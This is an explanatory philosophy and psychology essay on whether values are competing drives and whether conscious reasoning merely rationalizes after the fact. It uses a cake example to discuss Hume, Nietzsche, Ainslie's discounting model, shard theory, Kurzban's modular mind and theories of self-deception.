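# Are stated values just competing drives, with conscious reasoning as their press secretary?

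## What the claim says and what it denies

People explain much of what they do by naming things they care about, such as health, honesty or fairness. On one model of the mind, a concern for justice and a craving for snacks are the same sort of thing, a push towards some outcome. These pushes compete, and the strongest one produces the behaviour. Conscious reasoning then supplies a respectable explanation, as a press secretary does for government decisions she had no part in. Friedrich Nietzsche and the psychiatrist George Ainslie defended versions of the claim about competing pushes, and the psychologist Robert Kurzban defended the claim about conscious reasoning. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of the opposing view, that the values a person endorses on reflection have a standing that cravings lack.

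An everyday example is enough to separate the model's parts. Ruth tells her friends that she values her health, and she means it. On Thursday, she eats a slice of chocolate cake at a colleague's farewell. When someone at the table raises an eyebrow, she says that it was a special occasion. Because the example is invented, we can stipulate something that nobody at the table could know, which is that the occasion made no difference. She would have eaten the same cake if it had been in the office kitchen on an ordinary Tuesday.

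A *drive* is a standing disposition that pushes behaviour towards some outcome, whether or not the person is aware of it or approves of it. Ruth's appetite for sugar is a drive. Her concern for her health is also a drive if it ever moves her to act, and the dispute is over whether it is the same type of thing as the appetite. A *stated value* is what a person says, and usually believes, that they care about. In "Values with Greg Maio", an episode of the podcast *Opinion Science*, the psychologist Greg Maio remarks that people fall back on such statements in arguments, that most listeners agree with the principle, and that few speakers can say why they hold it. A *reflective value* is one that the person still endorses after thinking it over. If Ruth thought it over and found that she would gladly trade a few years of life for better dinners, health would be a stated value of hers but not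 a reflective one.

The model makes four claims about her:

- **(a)** Values are drives of one kind. Ruth's concern for her health and her appetite for cake differ in content and strength, and in nothing deeper.
- **(b)** Competition among the drives settles behaviour, and nothing above them is in charge. There is no further Ruth who hears both sides and picks.
- **(c)** People make up their conscious explanations afterwards, for an audience. "It was a special occasion" came after the cake and was meant for the colleague with the eyebrow.
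- **(d)** Stated values therefore have no special claim to be what the person really wants. Ruth's words are no better a guide to that than her empty plate.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others. Each row of the table gives an account of the cake that a person could hold without contradicting themselves.

| Account of the cake | (a) One kind | (b) Nothing in charge | (c) She invents the reason | (c) For an audience | (d) No special claim |
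|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Appetite won, and a franker Ruth says exactly that | yes | yes | no | no | open |
| Appetite won, and she invents the occasion to make sense of herself | yes | yes | yes | no | open |
| Reason could have stopped her and failed to, so she covers for it | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Appetite won and the excuse is for show, but health is what she really wants | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
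| Reason governs and she reports it truly, but only conduct shows what anyone wants | no | no | no | no | yes |

The table shows only that the claims can be separated. Deciding which row is true takes evidence and, for the last column, a different kind of argument.

### Competition without a referee

An essay on Hume from Philosophy Press uses nearly the same example to describe the ordinary view of temptation. Desire pulls towards a tasty, unhealthy dessert, reason pulls away from it, and the prudent person follows reason. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent defenders.

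David Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity* and the sections that follow it in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, denied that reason can move anyone to act or hold anyone back. He argued that reasoning finds out what leads to what. It can inform Ruth that cake is bad for her arteries, but that won't move her if she doesn't care about them. Only an impulse can stop an impulse, so whatever keeps her from eating the cake must itself be a passion. Some passions are calm, producing so little felt emotion that people mistake them for reason, the faculty that judges truth and falsehood. One of his examples is the love of life, which roughly describes Ruth's concern for her health. On this account, self-control doesn't require a separate faculty that does the controlling. What people call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, and which side prevails depends on the person's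 character and present mood.

Hume's position combines (a) and (b), but neither requires the other. Someone could hold that all of Ruth's motives are passions and that she also has a power to choose among them. Someone else could hold that reason is a distinct kind of motive but competes like any other and can lose.

Nor does (b) imply that conscious thought has no effect. In *Who's in charge anyway?*, published by Oxford University Press, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that decisions are never conscious, though images, memories and inner speech are. On his view, when Ruth hears herself think "just a small one", she takes the sentence for the decision, but an unconscious decision produced it. He concludes that a conscious self in control is an illusion. He also insists that consciousness makes a difference, because whatever enters it becomes available to many mental systems at once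 and lets them coordinate. He thinks people know their own decisions only by interpretation, but an interpretation can be correct. His view therefore supports a good deal of (b) and leaves most of (c) undecided.

Ruth's case may also be one of *akrasia*, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. She was akratic if she ate the cake while thinking she would do better to leave it, but not if the sight of it had changed her mind about what was best. Akrasia is a puzzle for anyone who thinks reason governs action, since they have to explain why it sometimes fails to. Hume found it unremarkable. He observed that people often knowingly act against their interest, and he took this as evidence that the prospect of the greatest good is only one influence on the will.

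### Made up, afterwards, for an audience

Akrasia concerns the eating, while the remaining terms concern what Ruth says and believes about it. If she gives the occasion as her reason but knows it had nothing to do with her eating, she is telling a small lie. If she gives that reason sincerely, it is *confabulation*, a false explanation of one's own behaviour given with no intent to deceive. A confabulated reason need not be flattering. "I must have been hungry" would also be confabulation if habit was the real cause.

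*Rationalization* is constructing, after a choice, reasons that would have justified it. The farewell party can supply such a reason, because someone who valued her health but made exceptions for real celebrations could sensibly have eaten the cake. *Self-deception* is holding a false belief because it is convenient, as Ruth would if she went on believing that she hardly ever touches cake despite a week of evidence against it. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that self-deception seems impossible because we model it on one person intentionally deceiving another, which would require Ruth to both know the truth and not know it. Without that model, Ruth doesn't need to secretly know how much cake she eats. She only needs to accept the comfortable belief more readily than the evidence warrants.

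The word "rationalization" in this sense comes from the British psychoanalyst Ernest Jones, who read a short paper on it at the first psychoanalytic congress in 1908. Freud (1929) credited that paper, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, with giving psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term". Jones credited Freud with the underlying principle that many mental processes have causes the person does not suspect.

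Jones's paper, reprinted in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913), had already distinguished making up an explanation from making one up for an audience. He thought everyone feels obliged to have a connected and logical account of himself, and will distort his own motives to get one. Some of these false explanations are mainly for private consumption, and Jones called them evasions. His example is a man from a Baptist family who examines the evidence for Baptist doctrine with a great show of fairness, finds it overwhelming, and is offended at the suggestion that he believes it because his father did. Other explanations are mainly for the public. Doctors once gave hysterical patients evil-smelling drugs such as valerian because they believed the smell would drive a wandering womb back to its place. Doctors kept prescribing valerian after that theory was abandoned, and neurology teachers, who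 needed a reason to give their students, said it was an "antispasmodic". Jones admitted that no sharp line divides the two groups and suggested using "rationalisation" for both.

Jones tested neither of these illustrations. His method also has a fault that matters for everything built on it. He held that we are right to suspect a concealed cause when a person thinks the origin of a belief or habit is too obvious to need looking into and resists the enquiry. By that rule, if Ruth were irritated at being questioned about the cake, her irritation would count as evidence against her.

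In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) also treats rationalization as invention but gives it a different use. He defines it much as above, as acting and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. He finds some cases easy to explain as attempts to look good, such as the person who, much like Ruth, claims to have eaten the last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward about it. He is more interested in cases where people come to believe the story. In one experiment he describes, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece, when they had made no real choice. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more, and those who thought they had chosen Thailand shifted toward Thailand.

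Cushman proposes that inventing reasons for what we did out of habit makes useful information available to later reasoning. Habits, instincts and social norms often steer people well without any reasoning, so they contain some of this information. Suppose Ruth takes cake at farewells because everyone does, then concludes, "I care about marking occasions." That doesn't explain why she took a slice on Thursday, but it may still be a decent guide to next month's party, where refusing the cake could hurt somebody's feelings. She could draw that conclusion alone on the bus home. This is a hypothesis about what rationalization is for, and Cushman allows that different kinds may occur in different contexts, so a private use would not rule out a public one.

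Even the word "afterwards" can be challenged. In a reply to Cushman, Holyoak and a co-author (2020) argue that people distort the features of their options before choosing, until one looks better than the others, and that this distortion drives the choice. On this account, Ruth would have exaggerated the importance of the party before she took the first bite. Her explanation would still be slanted, but it would be part of why she ate the cake, so the comparison with a press secretary who hears of decisions after others have made them would no longer fit.

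### Why the claim about authority needs another premise

Claims (a), (b) and (c) are about what causes behaviour and how people explain it, while (d) is about which of Ruth's wants should count as hers. Someone could know every cause of Thursday's slice and still wonder which wants those are, so the "therefore" in (d) needs a premise connecting it to the first three claims.

The premise may be that people really want whatever wins. If so, the cake example settles the matter. But it would also follow that a smoker who has tried and failed to stop four times really wants to smoke, and that there is nothing more to say about him. Most people would think that description leaves something out.

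Even if (a) is true and reflective values are drives like any other, they could still have special authority because of their role in a person's life. A last will and a shopping list are both ink on paper, but the will has authority because of the role people have given it. Claim (a) leaves open whether reflective values have such a role, and Frankfurt's side has to answer that question.

A more promising premise, drawn from (c), is that people who are wrong about why they acted are in no position to say what they want. But Ruth can be wrong that she acted because "it was a special occasion" and still be right when she says "I value my health." Her excuse is even some evidence, though weak, that she does, since someone who cared nothing for her health would hardly need one. A defender of the press-secretary view could fairly reply that Ruth may need the excuse only because she wants her colleagues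 to think she cares. Stating a value can itself be a way to make an impression. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* discusses people who appeal to values to justify their attitudes on issues such as nuclear weapons and abortion. If "I value my health" is a statement of that sort, (d) becomes much more plausible for Ruth and her health. But someone would have to show this separately for each value.

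Hume combined the factual claim and the claim about authority when he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He supported the "ought" by arguing that a passion, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot be true or false. On his view, reason can therefore condemn a passion only if it rests on a mistaken belief or leads to a badly chosen means. A critic can dispute the premise that passions represent nothing, but even if it is true, it doesn't justify eating the cake over declining it. Hume thought that preferring an acknowledged lesser good to a greater one was not contrary to reason, so reason cannot condemn Ruth for either choice. On these terms, neither her stated value nor her appetite has special authority. People who conclude that eating the cake revealed what she "really" wanted are again assuming that whatever wins is what she wants.

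People also disown some of their drives. Carruthers notes that people who learn from a test of implicit attitudes that they harbour a prejudice are often horrified and regard it as an alien part of themselves. Frankfurt's side can take this as a sign that only some wants represent the person. The other side can describe the horror as one more drive, opposed to the prejudice, so the reaction alone does not settle the dispute.

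This matters for two practical questions. The first is how far Ruth should trust her own account of her motives. If (c) is entirely right, asking herself why she ate the cake is a poor way to find out, and she would learn more by recording each slice for a month along with what was going on at the time. If her explanations are honest guesses, they are at least worth checking against that record. The second question is which of her wants she should act on. If her concern for her health has special authority, she has good reason to ask a colleague to keep the cake at the far end of the room, however poor her excuses have been. If it has no special authority, her request is only the result of one drive being stronger than another at that moment, and her appetite had just as much authority when it was stronger on Thursday. Her friends face a version of this problem too, since whoever organises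 her birthday must decide whether to go by what Ruth says or by what she eats.

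## The view that all values are competing drives

Hume held that only a passion can oppose a passion, and that the outcome depends on a person's character and present mood. This explains little about self-control. Ruth might ask where her concern for her health came from, why it guides her on Monday but not on Thursday, and how anyone keeps a resolution if a resolution is just another competing drive. The one-kind view, on which reflective values and appetites are drives of the same type, is most convincing when it can answer these questions, and three versions of it offer answers.

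### Resisting one craving with another

The oldest of them comes from Nietzsche, in *The Dawn of Day*, a book of 1881 that other translators call *Daybreak*. He counted six ways to fight a strong drive. Applied to Ruth and cake, they are:

1. She can avoid the occasions for eating it, for longer and longer stretches, until the craving weakens.
2. She can put the craving on a timetable, with cake on Sundays only, and have some peace in between.
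3. She can gorge on cake until it disgusts her, though Nietzsche warned that this usually ends badly.
4. She can tie the thought of cake to a painful thought, such as a hospital bed, until the cake itself becomes unpleasant to imagine. One of his own examples is the Christian who pictures the devil's scorn during sensual pleasure.
5. She can turn her energy elsewhere, by taking on an exhausting task or indulging some other appetite.
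6. She can weaken her whole body and mind, as ascetics do, and the craving will weaken with them.

Nietzsche denied that Ruth is free to take this advice, though a believer in willpower could accept all of it. He thought she has no power over whether she wants to fight the craving, which method she uses or whether it works. In his view, when she complains about her sweet tooth, one impulse is complaining about another. Her intellect is only the "blind instrument" of the rival craving, which might be a wish for rest, a fear of disgrace, or love.

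Nietzsche asserted this more than he argued for it. The list gives it some support, since the thought of a hospital bed can only deter someone who already fears hospitals, and indulging another appetite sets one drive against another. Avoiding occasions and keeping a timetable fit less well, because they look like the cool planning that people usually credit to reason. Nietzsche has to claim that some drive is behind the planning too. If Ruth looked for such a drive in herself and found none, he would not have been troubled, because he thought people know very little about their drives. This makes his claim hard to refute, much like Jones's rule about irritation.

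Nietzsche wrote that people can barely name their more common drives and know nothing of what strengthens them. He thought daily events feed some drives and starve others by chance, and that a drive unfed for months withers like a plant without water. He distinguished hunger, which needs real food, from the drives we call moral, most of which can be satisfied by imaginary experiences such as dreams. On the one-kind view, this difference makes moral drives easier to satisfy than hunger, but they are still the same type of thing.

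He also used dreams as evidence for how drives work. A sleeper's body receives much the same stimuli every night, such as the pressure of the bedclothes or the sound of a church bell, yet the dreams differ. He thought this was because a different drive is strongest each night and shapes how the sleeper interprets the stimuli. He thought we interpret waking life in the same way, only with less freedom. When a stranger in the street laughs at us, one person picks a quarrel, another checks his clothes, and a third is glad to have cheered somebody up, depending on which drive is strongest. He suggested that consciousness is "a more or less fantastic commentary" on an unknown text.

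Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, argues against reading these passages literally, as if drives were little people who complain and interpret, because explaining a person's choices by smaller choosers inside her explains nothing. But he doesn't think a drive is just a tendency to behave in some way. A man may be disposed to forget his keys every morning, and that disposition doesn't evaluate anything. Katsafanas proposes that a drive is a disposition that works through the way a person sees and feels about things. An aggressive man takes a cashier's distraction as a snub, and a rude remark then seems to him deserved. Being moved by a drive and being moved by reflective thought are therefore not separate processes, because the drive works by steering the thought.

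On this reading, Ruth's appetite shapes her reasoning before she eats, rather than leaving her to find a reason afterward. It makes the cake hard to ignore and makes the farewell look like a good reason to have some. On an ordinary Tuesday, the same appetite would have made a tiring morning look like a good reason. So the occasion could have made no difference to whether she ate, even though she sincerely saw it as a reason before she took a bite. This puts Nietzsche, as Katsafanas reads him, closer to Holyoak, who thinks people distort their view of their options before choosing, than to the press-secretary view.

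Not every drive is a value. Katsafanas gives the example of an ascetic who values celibacy despite a strong evolved disposition towards sex. In *Value, affect, drive*, he therefore reads Nietzsche as setting two conditions for valuing something: a drive must give the person a felt orientation towards it, and the person must not disapprove of that orientation. By this test, Ruth, who has a sweet tooth, values cake unless she disapproves of having one. The one-kind view can use this definition only if the disapproval also comes from a drive. Nietzsche's remarks on self-control imply that it does, but anyone who thinks disapproval can have another source has given up the one-kind view.

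Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche held any such theory. *Against Nietzsche's Theory of the Drives* (2015) argues that he gave inconsistent accounts of what a drive is, how much people can know about their drives, and how drives relate to conscious deliberation. *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche's Drive Psychology* (Mollison 2023) describes a continuing dispute over whether drives evaluate anything or are only causes. Katsafanas's version may well be tidier than Nietzsche's own, but for a defender of the one-kind view, the quality of the theory matters more than its faithfulness to Nietzsche.

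### Why resolutions fail, and why some hold

Nietzsche offered little besides the chance events of the day to explain why the same drive loses on Monday and wins on Thursday. George Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) offers a quantitative explanation. Ainslie writes of "interests" rather than drives. An interest is a pattern of behaviour that persists because it obtains some reward, and it dies out if the reward stops. A reward is anything that makes people repeat the behaviour that came before it. Ruth's interests in cake and in health conflict because their rewards come at different times.

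The timing matters because people give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Ainslie's formula for this is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is what it would be worth if it were immediate, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, so psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*.

Suppose k is 1 per day, which is very steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. Eating the cake is worth 60 to Ruth at the moment she eats it. Skipping it is worth 100, but only a day later, when she wakes up feeling well and pleased with herself. When the cake is in front of her, it is worth 60 and the next morning is worth 100/2, or 50, so she eats it. Ten days before the party, the cake is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the morning after is worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so she sincerely resolves to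 skip it. The two values cross half a day before the party. Ruth can change her mind without learning anything new, just because the cake is closer.

The reversal happens only if the curve has this shape. Economists often assume *exponential discounting*, in which each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. If a day's delay always halved a reward, Ruth would compare 60 with 50 at the party, and ten days earlier she would compare the same two numbers, each halved ten times. She would prefer the cake both times and never make the resolution.

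Ainslie argues that people can resist a nearer reward by bundling their choices. Suppose Ruth will face the same choice five times, once every two days, and comes to see today's choice as settling all five. Whether she eats the cake or skips it today, she expects to do the same each time, so she is now choosing between two series of rewards.

| When she faces the choice | Eating the cake, as valued today | Skipping it, as valued today |
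|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 |
| In 2 days | 20 | 25 |
| In 4 days | 12 | 16.7 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| In 8 days | 6.7 | 10 |
| Whole series | 107 | 114 |

The cake has the higher value in today's comparison but the lower value in the other four, and skipping it has the higher total. With only three choices, the cake's total would still be slightly higher (92 against 91.7), but with four it would be lower. Bundling would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because the cake would be ahead by the same ratio in every row.

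This is Ainslie's account of willpower. Ruth's present self can't force her future selves to do anything. But if she expects them to follow today's example, eating a slice of cake today means losing five good mornings instead of one. Ainslie compares this to repeated bargaining in which each party respects a truce because a single breach could end it. "Willpower" is a name for the extra weight that the later choices in the series give to her present one, and no separate faculty of will is involved.

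The account also explains why people are so inventive about exceptions. As Ruth sits at the table, her best outcome is to eat the cake today and skip it on the other four days. That is worth about 124, more than either series. She can expect it only if she believes that today doesn't count, and "it was a special occasion" would let her believe that. On Ainslie's account, the excuse would be useful even if no colleague had reacted, because it stops one slice from becoming a precedent. It would stop working if she used it every Thursday.

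A theory built on reward can explain a desire for cake more easily than a concern for justice, which satisfies no bodily need. Ainslie argues that people can generate much of their reward themselves, limited only by their appetite for it. He gives the example of a solitaire player who could declare a win whenever she liked, but who waits for the cards to allow it because she remembers that cheating has always made winning worthless. He thinks people sustain loves, faiths and theories in a similar way, by tying the satisfaction to rare events that they can't bring about at will. As evidence that such rewards follow the ordinary rules, he cites Heyman and Moncaleano (2021), who found that the chance to add up small numbers rewarded people's attention, even though nobody told them whether their sums were right. Their responses fitted the *matching law*, which says that people and animals divide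 their behaviour among activities in proportion to the reward each one brings. The finding is suggestive, but doing mental arithmetic is very different from caring about justice.

The theory also risks being true by definition. If a reward is anything that makes people repeat what they did, then every value that continues to motivate someone has been rewarding, and no observation could show otherwise. Ainslie's discount curve, however, implies two predictions that could fail. People's preferences should reverse as a reward comes near, and people should be more patient when they choose for a whole series of rewards at once. The arithmetic also requires that cake and health have values on a single scale, and whether the brain has such a scale is a question for neuroscience.

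### How reward could build a value

Ainslie explains how a person's interests compete, but says less about how a baby acquires them in the first place. *Shard theory*, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, begins with that question. Its proponents want to know how training by reward gives an AI system its goals, and they study people as the only existing example of a generally intelligent learner that acquires values this way.

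Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains the idea with a baby and a lollipop. The baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop reaches his tongue. The sugar triggers reward circuits that his genes built, and these strengthen whatever brain activity came shortly before. The circuits are crude, so they strengthen activity that didn't help along with activity that did. But an activity that brings lollipops, such as reaching for a bright red disc, will gain strength repeatedly, while random twitches won't. If crying makes somebody bring the lollipop within reach, crying gains strength too, and crying and reaching join into a longer pattern.

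A *shard* is a learned disposition of this sort, which steers behaviour when certain situations trigger it. As the child understands more of the world, his shards begin to respond to what he thinks about as well as what he sees, and so they affect his plans. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. An active juice shard makes the child more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice, and the plan he adopts reflects the bids of all the active shards. The adult Ruth might have a cake shard, triggered by the sight of icing, and a health shard, triggered by news of a friend's illness.

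Ainslie thinks that expected reward decides each contest. In shard theory, past reward explains why a disposition is strong, but the disposition needn't aim at reward. Udell points out that most people avoid heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding, because they foresee that it would build up a desire for heroin at the expense of everything they now care about. He also imagines someone who turns down a top law school because she expects it to worsen an egotistical streak she dislikes in herself. Ainslie could explain both refusals by the larger, later rewards that an addiction or a bad character would destroy, so the examples don't favor either theory.

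The would-be lawyer is thinking about which values to have, and shard theory's fullest account of reflective values concerns this kind of thinking. Udell suggests that reflection is a negotiation between shards. A person whose shards conflict keeps undoing her own work, like someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. She does better if she can find a single policy that gives each of her stronger shards what it steers towards in the situations where that shard is active. None of these shards constrains what the policy implies in other situations, so that could be almost anything. Udell notes that this looks a lot like moral philosophy, in which people search for a principle that agrees with their intuitions in every case where they have them.

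Ruth's policy might be to eat well except at real celebrations, which would suit both her concern for her health and her fondness for her colleagues. She would endorse it on reflection, and it would probably outlast any single craving because several of her dispositions support it. But it would still consist entirely of dispositions like the craving. Of the three versions, this one gives the fullest explanation of how a reflective value could be broader and more stable than an appetite and still be the same kind of thing.

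The explanation has trouble with sudden changes of mind. A man who has eaten pork all his life may give it up after hearing one good argument that pigs can suffer. A disposition that new should be too weak to override a lifelong habit. A defender can say that the argument linked pork to an old and powerful aversion to cruelty for the first time. But some people who accept most of the theory think it also needs a planner, which works out what would best satisfy the shards overall and can overrule any of them. Udell admits that the theory has no good account of why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes. He presents it as a research programme whose experiments have yet to be done, and says it will probably not work out.

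Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized the theory's starting point. Pope and Turner assume that experience shapes most of the brain's circuits from scratch, and that genes contribute mainly some simple reward circuitry. They argue that genes can't directly build in a fear of death, because genes have no way to locate the concept of death in a brain that has learned it. Miller replied that the same reasoning would show that genes can't build a retina. Natural selection keeps whichever gene variants happen to produce something that works, without the genes needing any access to the finished product.

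He also cited evidence on *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49 per cent and typically a negligible effect of growing up in the same family. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. He adds that the heritability of many traits rises with age, and that for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. If genes affected development only before birth and experience shaped it afterwards, he would expect heritability to fall with age.

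Shard theory's defenders accept that values are heritable but deny that this shows genes contain them. Mathematical ability is probably heritable too, they argue, and genes are unlikely to contain any mathematics. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons are first connected. This is a fair reply, because heritability doesn't show how genes affect a trait. But the reply lets genes influence values through more than a handful of reward circuits, and it doesn't explain why family upbringing seems to matter so little. Children in the same home presumably share many of the rewards and punishments that are supposed to build their values.

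The dispute matters more to shard theory than to the one-kind view. Miller's evidence bears on where drives come from, and a defender of the one-kind view can accept nearly any answer to that question. Even if Ruth inherited much of her concern for her health, she inherited her taste for sugar too, and the two could still be drives of the same type.

### Who does the choosing?

A more general objection applies to all three versions. If what Ruth does is the outcome of a competition between drives, then nobody seems to have chosen it, and Ruth is just the place where the competition happened. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman both hold that a real action has to come from the person, not merely from forces at work inside her.

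Nietzsche accepted much of this. He imagined someone admitting to having no idea what they are doing, and replied that this is true, but "you are being done at every moment". He thought people have always mistaken the passive for the active. In an interview with Marshall, in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, a Nietzsche scholar gives a less bleak account, in which the conscious self has no viewpoint above the drives and takes the perspective of whichever drives are dominant. This would explain why Ruth feels that she herself, and not some fear of illness, is condemning her appetite. But it also implies, awkwardly, that if the appetite was dominant while she ate, its perspective was hers then too.

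Katsafanas has a better reply. He says that drives reason and evaluate only as parts of a whole organism. We can take this to mean that Ruth is the one who finds the cake tempting and chooses it, while her drives explain how she does so. Similarly, Ruth's stomach digests her lunch, but Ruth is still the one who ate it. This answers the complaint that there is no chooser, but it doesn't show that she had any control over which drive won, and Nietzsche thought she had none.

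Ainslie can say that choosing consists of this bargaining. No one sets the price of bread in an open market, yet it changes with news about the harvest. Ruth's choice likewise changes with what she learns and expects, although no inner official makes it. Nor does she need an inner observer to notice that today's slice would set a precedent. That only takes a prediction about her future behaviour, which can change what the options are worth without anyone inside her reading it. It is harder to say what decides which series of choices she has in mind. Today's slice could belong to a series of three cakes this week or of ten farewells this year, and whether she does better to eat it can depend on which series she considers. Ainslie would have to say that her interests compete over this as well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of simple parts, suggests why such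 answers feel unsatisfying. In Minsky (2005), *The Self*, he proposes that people look for a single cause of everything they do and call it "I".

In shard theory, the best candidate for the chooser is the common policy. It would do most of what people want a chooser to do: hold steady from one situation to the next, keep Ruth away from some temptations, and lead her to refuse a future in which she cared about different things. If the theory also needs a planner, the reply becomes easier to believe, because something in Ruth now deliberates. But a planner that can overrule a lifelong habit because of one argument looks rather like reason opposing a passion, which Hume said could never happen. Those who propose a planner have left open whether it is a separate mechanism, a coalition of shards, or something in between. If it is separate and can overrule the drives, then something in Ruth is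 in charge of them, even if its only aim is to satisfy them.

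## The view that conscious reasoning is a press secretary

According to the press-secretary view, even if a planner in Ruth's head can overrule her cravings, she often doesn't know what it decided or why, and her explanations mainly serve to make her look good.

Kulkarni, a software engineer, tells a story much like hers in *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, a guest post on a newsletter that Kurzban writes for. He was eating chocolate cake in front of an open refrigerator while supposedly on a strict low-carb diet. When his wife walked in, he immediately told her that he was going for a run later and needed the glucose. He says he didn't know about the run until he heard himself mention it.

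### A speaker who lacks the facts

Kurzban and the psychologist Athena Aktipis set out the mechanism in *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), and Kurzban presented it to general readers in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*. It starts from the claim that natural selection gave us minds made of many *modules*. A module is a mental mechanism specialized for one task, with limited access to the information in other modules. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after you measure both, so the process that estimates length by eye isn't using what you learned from the ruler.

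Cechvala (2011), writing about the book, explains that some modules can't produce speech because they have no connection to the modules that put things into words. Ruth can therefore report only the information that reaches those language modules. Kurzban (2011) compares this with vision. Ruth's brain performs many computations to turn the light on her retina into a view of a room, but she experiences only the room. He suggests that the conscious modules likewise receive what they need for their work, and perhaps nothing about how a decision was made. When a colleague asks Ruth why she took the cake, she may have to put together an answer from whatever information she has, such as the fact that somebody is leaving.

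This explains why her answer might be wrong, but not why it should be flattering. The computations of Ruth's visual system are also hidden from her, but not to protect her reputation. Kurzban and Aktipis add that the modules that present a person to the world serve to influence what others think of her character, abilities and prospects, and that knowing the truth can make this harder. A press secretary can honestly deny a scandal only if he hasn't heard about it. If minds work the same way, natural selection would tend to keep some facts from these modules and let in falsehoods that make the person look good.

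Missing connections and strategic ignorance predict different mistakes. If Ruth's speech merely lacks access to the causes of her behaviour, she should be wrong about dull matters as often as embarrassing ones, and her mistakes should make her look bad about as often as good. If her ignorance has a social use, she should be wrong most often where the truth would harm her most. Confidently misreporting why one chose one of two identical pencils is evidence for missing connections, but not for a press secretary.

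Modules also offer a way to avoid the puzzle about self-deception that Mele described, in which one person must both know the truth and not know it. If one module holds an accurate record of the cake Ruth ate that week and the modules involved in speech hold a more comfortable one, no single module has to hold both. What she says about her diet then depends on which module's information controls her speech at that moment.

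Kurzban also uses modules to explain inconsistent conduct. A review of his book in Times Higher Education describes his answer to the economist Steven Landsburg, who wondered why people lock their refrigerators at night. Someone who could think through the costs of a snack and decline it wouldn't need a lock. But the lock makes sense if separate modules deal with snacks and with health, and certain cues make the snacking modules more impatient. It also makes sense on Ainslie's theory, because a person whose discounting will reverse their preferences at midnight has good reason to put the food out of reach at nine. The lock is evidence against a mind with one fixed ranking of options, but it doesn't show whether modules are the explanation.

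Kurzban is more cautious about consciousness itself than the slogan suggests. He guesses that the conscious modules do relatively little of the mind's work, but he also says that nobody knows what, if anything, consciousness is for, and he warns against sweeping claims about it. So his theory is mainly about the modules that produce speech. He was still defending the book's position in 2025, when Italia interviewed him in *The Modular Mind* about the social benefits of ignorance and false belief, the flaws in the idea of willpower, and why there is no little man in our heads.

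### The advantage of believing it

The press-secretary view needs a reason why sincere falsehoods would be more useful than ordinary lies. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers gave one in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that if animals gain by deceiving each other, they also gain by detecting deception. Better detection would then favour deceivers who are not conscious of their deception, because they are less likely to give it away.

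von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this into a full theory. Suppose a man asks his sister for a loan and promises to pay it back by spring. If he knows he probably won't, he has to control his voice and face, and she may notice the effort. He also has to keep the true state of his finances in mind while describing a false one, which is tiring and makes slips more likely. If he sincerely expects to repay her, he has neither problem. And when spring comes and he can't pay, "I honestly meant to" will probably get him gentler treatment than she would give a swindler.

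But sincerely believing something false can also hurt the believer. A man who really believes he will have the money may offer his car as security and lose it. The argument works best if an accurate estimate survives somewhere in his mind and still guides what he does, so that he talks confidently about repayment but finds some reason to keep the car out of the deal. Modules would make this possible. Without a surviving estimate, he is just an optimist, and his optimism is about as likely to hurt him as his sister. Experiments on self-deception should therefore look for accurate information that affects what people do while they sincerely deny it.

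Listeners can adapt as well. The sister may stop caring whether her brother means it and look at whether he repaid the last three loans. Once enough people judge by track record, seeming sincere helps a borrower less, and the only way to look reliable is to repay some debts. Trivers's argument therefore predicts that people deceive themselves sometimes, mostly where others can't easily check, rather than that they hide all their motives from themselves.

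Kulkarni also asks why evolution would add a press secretary instead of correcting the drives that need excusing. His answer comes from AI engineering. Retraining a large AI model to remove one behaviour can damage its other abilities, so engineers often leave the model unchanged and attach a small set of new parameters that adjusts its output. He proposes that the brain's old drives are similarly hard to edit, and that a habit of explaining ourselves was easier to add on top of them. But a language model's output consists of words, so changing what it says changes what it does. Ruth eats as well as talks, and the comparison gives no reason to expect that the extra layer would change only her talk. Engineers add such layers in order to change behaviour.

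The writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson took the argument furthest, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people hide their selfish motives, the elephant of the title, from themselves in order to hide them from others, and that these motives have also shaped public institutions. They compare each institution's official purpose with how people use it. Patients say they want to get well, but most show little interest in comparing surgeons' results, and extra treatment often adds little to their health. Simler and Hanson infer that people also use medicine to show that they care about each other, much as they bring soup to a sick friend. They make a similar argument about charity, since many donors give without asking how much good their money will do.

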